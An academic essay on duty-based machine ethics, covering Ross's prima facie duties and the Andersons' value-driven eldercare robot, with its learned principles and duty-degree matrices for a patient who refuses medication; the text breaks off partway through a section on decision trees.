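# Duty-based and value-driven reasoning in the design of ethical autonomous agents

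## What an agent guided by several duties has to do

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence and philosophy that deals with machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. It usually concerns autonomous agents, which are robots or programs that sense their surroundings and choose their next action without waiting for an instruction. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes machine ethics, which is ethics for the system itself, from the larger debate about AI as a tool that people make and use, which covers topics such as privacy, bias and manipulation.

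Care robots make a good test case because even routine work with an elderly person involves several moral demands at once. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) describe a robot that has brought a patient's medicine when it was due and reminded the patient to take it, but the patient has refused. The robot's battery is full, and it has not yet given any warning. They score each of its six possible actions in whole numbers against seven duties. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient again, try to engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer such as a nurse, notify the overseer immediately, or return to its waiting position until a new task comes up. Charging and engaging the patient are pointless here, but a sensible person might defend any of the other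 four actions.

The values at stake, meaning the things worth protecting, are the patient's health and his say over what happens to his own body. A duty specifies what the agent should do about a value, such as prevent harm to the patient or respect his wishes. Duties conflict when the action that best satisfies one violates another. The robot faces such a conflict because sending for the nurse protects the patient's health but overrides his wishes, while going back to wait respects his wishes but risks his health.

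Which duty should prevail depends on how much harm would follow if the patient didn't take the medicine. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a robot, ETHEL, working in an assisted living facility. ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable, but he is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. Only a little comfort is at stake, so respect for his wishes prevails and the robot accepts the delay. When it reminds him again some time afterwards, the medicine matters more, since a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a good deal of pain without it. He ignores the robot. Preventing harm now outweighs respecting his wishes, so ETHEL explains the problem to him and, when he doesn't answer, goes to find a nurse. At the end of the story, its battery is low and it returns to the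 charger, because it also has a duty to keep itself in working order.

A manufacturer can make a machine safe without enabling it to reason about ethics. A pill dispenser that locks after the prescribed dose prevents overdoses, but its designers did all the moral thinking, and the device contains no representation of harm or of anybody's wishes. The philosopher James Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents. He contrasted them with explicit ethical agents, which process ethical information and work out from it what to do. Built-in limits work well where the designer can foresee the danger and the right response is to refrain from something. They help little in the case of the refused medicine, where refraining is one of the options and may be the worst. Anderson and Anderson therefore want machines to use ethical considerations to choose the best action in every situation, not just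 to rule out forbidden ones. They include even basic choices such as whether to stay awake, which uses energy and shortens the machine's life.

### Ross's seven duties

The moral theory behind ETHEL dates from 1930. W. D. Ross was an Oxford philosopher, better known in his lifetime as an editor and translator of Aristotle. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, divided duties into seven kinds, each resting on a different sort of fact about the agent's circumstances:

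- **Fidelity** rests on a promise the agent has made. Ross included implicit promises, such as the undertaking not to lie that comes with entering a conversation.
- **Reparation** rests on a wrong the agent has done.
- **Gratitude** rests on services that other people have done for the agent.
- **Justice** rests on a distribution of happiness, actual or possible, that does not match what people merit. The duty is to upset or prevent it.
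- **Beneficence** rests on the mere fact that there are others whose condition the agent can make better.
- **Self-improvement** rests on the fact that the agent can improve its own character or understanding.
- **Non-maleficence** is the duty not to injure others.

Ross did not claim that his list of duties was final, and he shortened it himself a few pages later. He reasoned that virtue and knowledge are equally good wherever they occur, so the duties to improve oneself and to improve others have the same basis, and that matching happiness to merit is another way of producing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties once justice and self-improvement are absorbed into beneficence. Ross kept non-maleficence separate because, although injuring someone incidentally fails to do them good, he held that people recognise the duty not to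 injure as distinct and stricter. For example, we do not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive.

Ross's list of duties does not include respect for a patient's right to refuse treatment. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) took respect for autonomy from the biomedical ethics of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who listed it alongside three of Ross's duties.

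### Why more than one duty

Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. Immanuel Kant held that certain duties, including keeping promises and telling the truth, may never be broken for the sake of a duty such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so any apparent conflict between duties is settled by asking which action produces the most good.

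Ross argued against Kant with an ordinary case. Someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but on the way could prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Nearly everyone thinks it right to break the appointment. Moore's theory supports the same choice, so Ross used a numerical example to argue that it does so for the wrong reason. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, that another act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing, and that the two acts are otherwise equal in their effects. If the only duty is to produce the most good, the agent must break the promise. Ross thought that almost nobody would agree on reflection, and that only a much larger difference in good could justify breaking it.

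Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal. Keeping the promise strengthens general trust in promises by some amount x and breaking it weakens that trust by y, so the comparison is between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise is better whenever x + y is greater than 1. Ross answered with a case in which the act that breaks the promise produces 1,000 + x + y + z units of good for B, where z is as small as you like. Subtracting y for the damage to trust leaves 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping the promise produces, so the utilitarian has to break the promise for the sake of z. Ross also imagined two men dying together alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Neither keeping nor breaking it could affect general trust, but Ross did not believe the duty would disappear.

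These cases are good evidence that people do not treat promises as forecasts of benefit, but they are weaker as a refutation of Moore. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge pointed out in 1932 that there are also promises nobody thinks binding, such as a promise of money to a beggar who turns out to be a rich miser in disguise. A utilitarian can easily explain this, since honouring promises obtained by deceit does no good in general, whereas Ross had to argue that the miser's lie had broken an implied contract to tell the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several such exchanges and concludes that the promise cases are far from decisive against Moore's side.

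The designer of a care robot does not have to prove that morality has several foundations. It is enough that competent people's judgements about cases depend on several considerations, and that a machine with only one of them would get some cases wrong. Anderson and colleagues came to this view after trying a theory with a single principle. Their first program, JEREMY, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, the user entered an estimate of pleasure, which the program scored from −2 to 2, and a likelihood, which it scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two, added up the products for everyone affected, and recommended the action with the highest total. An action very likely to please one person somewhat (0.8 × 1) and somewhat likely to displease another very much (0.5 × −2) scores −0.2. The calculation is simple, and a machine may well do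 it more strictly and impartially than a person. The group gave up the theory because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

### Prima facie duty and actual duty

In the most influential part of his theory, Ross explains how there can be a duty to keep promises even if it is sometimes right to break one. He calls this a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. An act is a prima facie duty because of a single feature, such as keeping a promise. One's actual duty, or duty all things considered, depends on all the act's morally significant features together.

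Ross compared the distinction to mechanics. Gravity tends to move a body in a certain direction, but how the body actually moves depends on all the forces acting on it, and the law of gravity still holds when the body moves another way. Similarly, breaking the appointment tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, and tends to be right because it relieves distress. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that a closer look might dispel, while he meant an objective feature of the situation. The promise still counts when the duty to help at the accident outweighs it, and the person who broke it may still owe something to the friend who waited.

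When the patient refuses medicine, the robot therefore still has a duty to respect the patient's wishes, even if pain is expected. That duty is as strong a reason not to call the nurse as it was before, but the expected harm is a stronger reason to call.

### The gap Ross left

On Ross's account, right acts are those with "the greatest balance of *prima facie* rightness" over prima facie wrongness among all the acts open to the agent. Ross denied that agents could calculate this balance, because he saw no general rules for estimating how strict one duty is compared with another. As rough guidance, he held that keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services carry a great deal of weight, and that not harming normally comes before doing good. Beyond that, he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross (1877—1971)*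 explains the line as an appeal to the personal judgement that a person of good character exercises when no rule settles the matter.

Ross had reasons for not giving a formula for weighing duties. He thought that general duties are self-evident to a mature mind, as axioms are, but that a verdict on a particular act is never more than a probable opinion. He compared reaching such a verdict to judging a poem, since nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from a list of its merits and defects. He also observed that his rivals had no formula either, because anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must rely on an opinion about which is the greater good.

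John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory with several principles and no reasoned way of weighing them is "but half a conception". To avoid this, he ranked his own principles of justice strictly, so that no gain under the second could justify a violation of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Ross's behalf that a strict ranking also has absurd results when a trivial violation would bring an enormous benefit to the worst off.

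Philosophers can leave the argument there, but someone who has to program a robot cannot. Anderson and colleagues require a theory that guides action to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be possible to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argue that Ross's theory can fail all four requirements without a decision procedure. An act can be right under one duty and wrong under another, so the agent does not know what to do. Worse, people can do as they please and claim afterwards that the duty on their side was the weightiest. This last charge is a little unfair to Ross, who asked for the fullest reflection on every aspect of the act and never offered judgement as a licence to do as one pleases. But the problem still applies to a machine, because a robot has only what its designers put into it, while a person who reads Ross has a lifetime of practice in judging cases.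 If the designers put in seven duties and no way to settle conflicts, the robot will either stall at the first refusal or act on some accident of the programming, such as the order in which the code lists the duties.

The Andersons propose to derive the missing procedure from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Defenders of prima facie duties have always maintained that in many such cases it is obvious which duty should prevail. The Andersons would therefore collect cases on which ethicists agree and have a learning program find a general test that fits them all. Ross might have approved of the starting point, since he regarded the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics. He would have doubted the next step, because he held that no act is ever actually right just because it falls under some general description, and a learned test is such a description. The attempt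 is reasonable because the test has to work only for one robot with a handful of actions in one kind of setting. They add that it would be unwise to let such machines operate at all where ethicists cannot reach a consensus.

### What "value-driven" means

An agent built on this plan is called a value-driven agent. It chooses each action by ranking its options with a principle learned from cases that have already been judged. A principle here is a test that takes two actions and returns whether the first is ethically preferable to the second. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the approach in both a simulated robot and a real one.

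A value-driven agent's principle compares actions by how far each one satisfies or violates the agent's duties. Values enter through those duties, and the agent holds no ranking of the values themselves, such as health above autonomy, so the name can mislead. Other researchers use similar words for agents that do rank values directly. Liao and colleagues mention this work under the heading of value-based practical reasoning, a field in which Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon are prominent. Researchers in that field justify an action by the value it promotes, and an ordering of values helps determine which argument succeeds. In the medicine case, an agent with a fixed ranking of health over autonomy would override the patient at the first refusal, however little the medicine mattered, and one with the opposite ranking would never override him. ETHEL acts differently at the first and second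 reminders. A ranking that shifts with the circumstances could reproduce this, but someone would have to specify how it shifts, and Liao and colleagues note that the work on value-based reasoning has not considered how to derive preferences between actions from cases.

The designer first chooses the duties, then describes situations and actions in a form that a program can handle, and then adds a way to settle conflicts between the duties. After that, the agent can select an action and explain it, and the designer can test whether its choices are right. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, adds an earlier step, which is to find cases on which people already agree and derive the duties from them.

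## Choosing the duties and the scale on which they are measured

### One measure or several duties

An agent with a single measure of good, such as pleasure, needs no method for settling conflicts between duties, because it only has to add up the effects of each action. JEREMY, the utilitarian program that Anderson and colleagues wrote and then gave up, works this way. The Andersons describe a dispute that brings out its limits in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. Two residents of an assisted living facility want the television remote at the same time, and a robot has to decide who gets it. Suppose that JEREMY's user enters these estimates:

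| Who gets the remote | Effect on him | Effect on her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He does | Very likely, very pleasant: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | Somewhat likely, somewhat unpleasant: 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| She does | Very likely, somewhat unpleasant: 0.8 × −1 = −0.8 | Very likely, somewhat pleasant: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0 |

JEREMY recommends giving him the remote, and will do so every morning as long as the estimates stay the same. The robot in the story gives it to her, and explains to him that he saw his favourite show the day before. JEREMY has no input for what happened the day before. A user could enter her growing resentment as displeasure, but the unfairness would then count only to the extent that it upset her.

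Anderson and colleagues gave up JEREMY's theory only because it conflicts with ethicists' intuitions. It can meet their other three requirements. The case against a single measure therefore rests on intuition, and anyone who distrusts intuition can dispute it.

The Andersons had praised Ross's theory for allowing "needed exceptions" to each duty. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this begs the question, since a moral theory is supposed to tell us whether the exceptions people make every day are justified. They defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which happiness is the only good and an action is right if its results are good enough, even if they are not the best possible. In the preprint, they define "good enough" as making some people happier without making anybody unhappy. Neither way of handing over the remote meets this demanding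 condition. Elsewhere in the preprint, they relax it for a case in which Paul must put up with a tolerable pain because Peter will die without the medicine.

Lucas and Comstock imagine an agent called HedonMed that follows their theory, and argue that it makes the same decision as the Andersons' robot about when to override an elderly patient who won't take a medicine. It can do so because it counts autonomy as part of welfare, since people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. As long as a missed dose does no damage, pestering the patient only reduces happiness. As the danger grows, it eventually outweighs that loss, and HedonMed overrides the patient.

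This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the preprint, HedonMed's starting values come from the same kind of expert judgement as the Andersons', and HedonMed would also withhold any verdict so unpopular that people would switch the system off. Two agents set up to match the same experts will agree, at least at first. The agreement does show that the medicine case cannot distinguish the two theories, and that a designer who cared only about reminders could manage with one measure.

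Lucas and Comstock expect the two agents to diverge later. The agents are most likely to do so when a competent adult makes a free and informed decision to refuse treatment. Anderson and colleagues describe a patient whose long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication and who refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. They hold that the health care worker must accept his decision. HedonMed would override an autonomous choice on the rare occasions when welfare required it, so it might well keep pressing him to take it. The practical dispute is smaller than the philosophical one, because Lucas and Comstock concede that the technology HedonMed needs does not exist yet. Until it does, they would give machines rules of thumb that look much like Ross's duties.

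### Where the list comes from

Medicine has a list of duties ready to use. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, built an adviser for health care workers on Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. These are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice, which here means distributing care and its burdens fairly. The last three come from Ross's list of duties. The team chose the four principles for practical reasons. Four duties are easier to handle than Ross's seven, one member had a background in biomedical ethics, and health care workers usually have the information needed to judge how far a duty is involved. The team also thought that ethicists agree more about medicine than about other fields.

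MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has rejected a recommended treatment, and the health care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma does not involve justice, so the program uses only the other three duties.

A list of duties written for doctors leaves gaps when the agent is a robot. The Andersons' slides for a talk hosted by Internet2 (2017) list seven duties for the eldercare robot: honour commitments, maintain its own readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy, and prevent immobility. Medical ethics has no principle that covers readiness, which for a robot means keeping its battery charged. There is also little need in medical ethics for a separate duty about patients who sit still for hours, but a robot that patrols a day room can respond when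 it finds one.

A designer can also derive the duties from an ethicist's judgments about individual cases. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present *GenEth*, a program that starts with no duties. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, names the morally relevant features, and tells the program which action is preferable. The program then infers which duties would explain that judgment. The resulting list contains only duties that the cases require, so it omits any duty that the ethicist's cases don't raise. If nobody enters a case about a robot repeating a resident's medical history in a corridor, the list will contain no duty about privacy.

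The people who will live and work with the robot are more likely to think of the corridor. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked them about a robot planned for a Swiss nursing home. It would find a resident, remind them of a therapy appointment, and walk with them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with open questions about what mattered at each step, both now and with a robot. Participants then chose the three most important values for each task from 14 cards, each showing a value and its definition. Two 90-minute focus groups followed, one mainly of staff and one mainly of residents, who watched a real robot act out parts of the job.

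Each of the 14 values on the cards had supporters among the participants, who raised eight more in the interviews and discussions: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest this is because autonomy comes up mostly when a resident refuses therapy, while safety matters throughout the journey. The count therefore measures how often a value comes up in the job, and designers should not use it to measure the value's importance.

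The groups differed on points that a robot would have to deal with every day:

- **Refusing therapy.** Everyone agreed that the resident has the last word. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try persuasion first, but the residents as a group did not ask for this.
- **Walking back alone.** Some residents wanted to return to their rooms without the robot. Caregivers worried that some of them could not judge the danger, and one said that "in this case, safety comes first."
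- **Personal conversation.** Residents seemed willing to let the robot know about their hobbies and former jobs. All the relatives objected to its having information about the family.
- **Manner.** Residents connected respect with having their decisions recognised, while two relatives thought that the robot should show some authority, politely.
- **Efficiency.** Only caregivers and therapists raised it.

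The study included only five residents, all from one home, so it cannot show what elderly people in general want, and Zhong and Schmiedel warn that priorities may differ elsewhere. It is better evidence that experts can miss things when they draw up a list of duties. Every group in the nursing home raised privacy, which is not among MedEthEx's duties or the eldercare robot's seven.

The study also casts doubt on how the Andersons treat one of the robot's actions. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that when a resident refuses, the robot should accept the refusal and tell the staff, to respect autonomy while still looking after the resident. On the slides hosted by Internet2, notifying the overseer violates respect for autonomy more than any other action. Both views are defensible, since a nurse who learns of a refusal may only ask about it or may pressure the resident. Zhong and Schmiedel themselves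 warn that residents could come to feel watched by the staff through the robot. A designer therefore needs to know how nurses will respond to a notification before scoring "notify".

A value should become a duty only if some available actions satisfy it better than others, since otherwise it cannot help the robot choose. A robot deciding between knocking and waiting can pick the more private option, but it cannot pick the more competent one in the same way, because competence is mostly a property of the whole machine. Values like competence belong in the engineering requirements. Deciding which group should prevail when groups disagree about a score is a separate problem that interviews do not solve.

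### Features, duties and degrees

Anderson and Anderson turn such considerations into numbers in two steps. They first give each ethically relevant feature of an action a degree. Such a feature is a property that counts morally for or against the action, such as the harm it causes, and its degree is a whole number showing how strongly it is present (positive) or absent (negative). Each feature then gives the agent one duty, either to maximise or to minimise that feature. A duty to maximise has the same degree as its feature, while a duty to minimise has that degree with the opposite sign. For example, an action with a degree of 2 for harm has a degree of −2 for the duty to minimise harm. A positive degree for a duty therefore always means that the action satisfies it.

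GenEth uses the ethicist's answer to infer whether a duty is to maximise or minimise a feature. If the feature is present in the preferred action or absent from the other one, the program infers a duty to maximise it, and in the reverse case a duty to minimise it. This rule can go wrong when the preferred action has a moral drawback. In one of the Andersons' examples, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane, and the ethicist wants the car to take control, which overrides the driver. If this were the first case entered, the rule taken literally would produce a duty to minimise respect for the driver's autonomy. The program displays the duties for the ethicist to confirm, so the ethicist can catch the mistake.

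The scale and the list of duties grow when judgements contradict each other. If two cases have the same features to the same degrees, an action can't be right in one while the matching action is wrong in the other. In one of the car cases, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist says that the car should not take control. In another, a driver is going far over the limit for no good reason, and the ethicist says that it should. If the program has only two duties so far, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping within the speed limit, each scored from −1 to 1, then in both cases taking control gets −1 and 1, and leaving the driver alone gets 1 and −1. The ethicist's opposite verdicts therefore contradict each other.

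Unless one of the verdicts is a mistake, either a feature is missing or the scale is too coarse. The Andersons' full scores for these cases address both problems. They include a duty to prevent imminent harm to persons, which is satisfied by leaving the driver alone in the hospital case and is not involved in the other. They also score the reckless driver's speeding at 2 instead of 1. Either change would remove the contradiction, but the two lead to different behaviour later, so the ethicist has to say which difference between the cases mattered. With the wider scale alone, a program could infer that moderate speeding is tolerable and extreme speeding is not, and the car would then stop a driver racing to hospital at very high speed.

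Sometimes the scale has to be widened. In another case, a bale of hay lies ahead, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. On the duty to prevent a collision, taking control scores −1 and leaving the driver to brake scores −2, a difference that a scale from −1 to 1 cannot record. The method adds detail only where judged cases require it, which keeps the representation small, but it finds a gap only after someone has entered two cases that expose it.

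### What the degrees mean in MedEthEx

A number is useful only if different people would assign it to the same facts. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues gave each degree a meaning in words:

| Degree | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will likely prevent severe harm | This action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
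| +1 | This action will likely prevent some harm | This action will likely improve it somewhat | The worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | This action is not likely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| −1 | This action will likely cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
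| −2 | This action will likely cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | Not used |

Two degrees of autonomy go unused because the dilemma always involves the patient's autonomy but never involves forcing treatment on anyone. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences of refusing, and is free of outside pressures such as a lack of money and inner constraints such as pain or an irrational fear. Three possible levels of harm at stake, three of benefit, and two kinds of refusal give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

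In the table, for example, trying again to change the mind of the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds scores 2 for non-maleficence, 2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his decision scores −2, −2 and 2 on the same duties. For users who don't know the table, the group designed an interface that asks questions about the case and converts the answers into degrees.

These definitions suit a choice between two actions and are hard to extend to more. A beneficence score of −2 means that "the other action" would have done the patient a lot of good. The eldercare robot has six actions, so its designers need a fixed point of comparison, such as what would happen if the robot did nothing. The autonomy column also combines what the worker does with what the worker believes about the patient's state of mind. A worker who mistakes a frightened patient for a calm and well-informed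 one will enter 2 instead of 1 for accepting the refusal, and may get the wrong advice even though the program is working correctly.

### How scoring goes wrong

A single degree has to represent several quantities. Bentham treated such quantities separately. According to an account of his method from Lander University, the value of a pleasure or pain considered by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they initially combined a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one level. An hour of bad pain and a month of mild discomfort may therefore both be scored −1, although a nurse would respond to them very differently.

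In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders benefit by one unit each, violating the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but with only one shareholder, −2 is enough. They see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

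Hooker and Kim's arithmetic assumes that the agent adds up degrees across duties. The preprint of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* also totals the three degrees of a reminder. The Andersons' programs instead learn minimum requirements for each duty, and such a requirement can rule out a grave violation of autonomy however large the benefit is. Hooker and Kim's example is still awkward for the scale, because with a range from −2 to 2 the designer must either give small benefits to 10,000 people the same score as a benefit to one person or extend the range enormously.

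A scorer can also count one effect under two duties. MedEthEx's training cases include a patient with incurable cancer who refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The ethicist's answer is to try again to change his mind. Anderson and colleagues count the same loss twice when they score accepting his refusal, giving it −1 for non-maleficence because he will die sooner and −1 for beneficence because he loses the chance of a somewhat longer life.

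The double entry affects the verdict. In another training case, a patient refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The right answer here is to accept his refusal. Trying again scores 0, 1 and −1, and accepting scores 0, −1 and 1. If the cancer patient's lost months counted only as a lost benefit of one degree, his case would have the same scores but the opposite verdict. The designer could fix this by scoring the lost months as a significant loss, 2 instead of 1, which would also describe the loss of a few months of life more naturally. The eldercare robot's list also risks counting the same thing twice, because it has separate duties about harm and immobility, and an immobile patient may suffer harm.

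The same people often supply both the degrees and the verdicts, which makes such errors hard to notice. Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons as saying that ethicists' intuitions determined both how far each action satisfied or violated a duty and which action was preferable. An ethicist who already thinks that the doctor should try again may, without any dishonesty, score the refusal as slightly more harmful. A simple safeguard would be to have one person score the actions and another, who has not seen the scores, judge the case.

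MedEthEx's scale makes almost no use of probability. JEREMY's calculation included how likely each pleasure was, but MedEthEx's definitions cover only whether an action will "likely" cause harm. If one patient in five would die after refusing a treatment, death is not the likely result, so on a literal reading accepting the refusal gets 0 for non-maleficence, the same as if there were no danger. Few doctors would score it that way, but to score it differently they have to use a rule that the table doesn't contain.

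Anderson and Anderson reply that time and probability are meta-features, which affect the degrees of ethically relevant features but are not such features themselves. They assign meta-features to the parts of the system that determine those degrees at a given moment, so the principle that compares actions can stay the same while its inputs change.

The reply works well for time. In the medication robot that Scientific American describes, an overseer, typically a doctor, enters when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses these figures to recalculate its degrees as time passes. The preprint of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* gives the example of a patient who has missed a dose. Early on, a reminder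 gets 0 for non-maleficence, 0 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. Later it gets 1, 1 and −1, and later still 2, 2 and −1. The reasons to remind the patient grow with the delay, while the intrusion stays the same.

Probability is harder to handle this way. The component that supplies the degrees could multiply the severity of a harm by its likelihood, as JEREMY did, but a severe harm with an even chance of happening would then get the same degree as a mild harm that is certain (0.5 × 2 = 1 × 1). A principle that receives only the result cannot treat the two cases differently. If ethicists judge them differently, GenEth's rule about contradictions applies, and the designer has to add a separate feature for risk.

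## Describing situations and actions so that duties can be computed

MedEthEx gets its degrees from a health care worker who answers questions about one patient. A robot working in a day room can't stop to ask anyone, and it needs degrees for every available action each time something changes. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes how the eldercare robot turns sensor data into movement. The software first reduces the data to a short list of true-or-false statements, which it uses to score each action against each duty. It then compares the actions using a learned principle and sends the best one to the motors.

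The principle receives only these scores. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, hold that, for ethical purposes, an action is characterised "solely" by the degrees of its ethically relevant features. A kind warning and a threatening one therefore count as the same action if their degrees are the same. Every action must also have a degree for every duty, which is 0 for duties it doesn't affect.

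### The formal model

Liao and colleagues formally define a value-driven agent as a combination of a language, a set of situations, an action matrix for each situation, and a principle.

The language L = (Atom, A, D) is the agent's vocabulary, where Atom is the set of perceptions it can have, A the set of actions it can take and D the set of duties it can have. The eldercare robot's language has six actions (the columns of the first table below), seven duties (the rows) and ten perceptions: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned, and ignored warning.

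The actions are broad goals. "Remind", for example, covers telling the patient that a dose is due, fetching the medicine and bringing it over. Anderson and Anderson treat the smaller steps within a goal as having no ethical significance of their own, so the model does not score them.

A situation is the full list of perceptions, each marked true or false. If P is the set of true perceptions, the situation is S = P ∪ {¬p : p is in Atom but not in P}, where ¬p means "not p". Any perception not in P counts as false, so the agent cannot record that a perception is unknown. When the patient has refused his medicine and the battery is full, P contains medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication and fully charged, and the other six perceptions are false. SIT is the set of all situations.

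The duty profile of action a in situation S, written v_S(a), is the list of the action's degrees, one for each duty. The action matrix M_S collects the profiles of all the actions in S, and M_SIT is the set of these matrices for all situations.

The principle, π, is a set of alternative clauses, each giving a lower bound for every duty differential. Action a passes a clause against action b if, for every duty, the degree of a minus the degree of b is at least the clause's bound for that duty. Action a is preferable to b if it passes at least one clause against b and b passes none against a. If each passes a clause against the other, neither is preferable. The eldercare robot's principle has ten clauses.

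The whole agent is then Ag = (L, SIT, M_SIT, π). Nothing in this definition changes while the robot works. A recurring situation has the same matrix each time, so the past can affect the robot's choice only if one of the ten perceptions records it.

### The matrix after a refusal

For the refused medicine, Liao and colleagues give these degrees:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
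|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

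The "warn" column means that warning the patient satisfies the duty to minimise harm by one degree, violates the duties to do good and to respect autonomy by one degree each, and does not affect the other four. The "seek task" column means that going back to wait for a new task violates readiness and the duty to minimise harm by one degree each, satisfies the duty to do good by one degree, and does not affect the rest.

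Some of these entries are puzzling, such as the 1 that charging scores for readiness when the battery is already full. The degree probably reflects each activity's effect on the battery, since a robot on its charger stays full while one that moves about runs down. That would explain the −1 for reminding, engaging and seeking a task, but not the 0 for warning and notifying, which also use power.

Other entries are easier to understand next to a second matrix, which Anderson and colleagues use to show reminding as the best action. Its degrees fit a moment when a dose is due and the robot has not yet mentioned it. For five of the seven duties, the degrees are identical to those above. For the other two, every degree changes:

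| Action | Honour commitments: dose due | Honour commitments: after refusal | Minimise harm: dose due | Minimise harm: after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seek task | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Most of this makes sense. While the robot still has to remind the patient, doing anything else breaks that commitment, and no harm is expected yet. Once the patient has refused, the robot has kept its commitment, and only warning or notifying addresses the harm.

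The reason a second reminder would break a commitment is less clear. ETHEL gave one and was right to do so. The designers may have wanted to stop the robot from nagging, but nagging is more naturally treated as a violation of autonomy. MedEthEx gives −1 for autonomy when someone tries again to change a patient's mind, while the robot's matrix gives another reminder 0.

The degrees for doing good are also odd, because they are the same in both matrices. They seem to represent the good that the robot might do by looking for someone to help, which only "seek task" allows. They can't be measuring the benefit of a medicine, because reminding a patient to take it scores −1 even when the dose is due.

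### How a decision tree fills in the matrices

Ten true-or-false perceptions give 2^10 = 1,024 situations. Each situation's matrix has 6 × 7 = 42 degrees, which makes 43,008 degrees in all. Many of these situations cannot occur. Suppose a battery can't be both low and full, a patient can refuse only after a reminder, and he can ignore only a warning he has received. Each of these three pairs of perceptions then has three possible combinations instead of four, and the remaining four perceptions have 16. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 432 situations and 18,144 degrees, which is still far too many to enter by hand.

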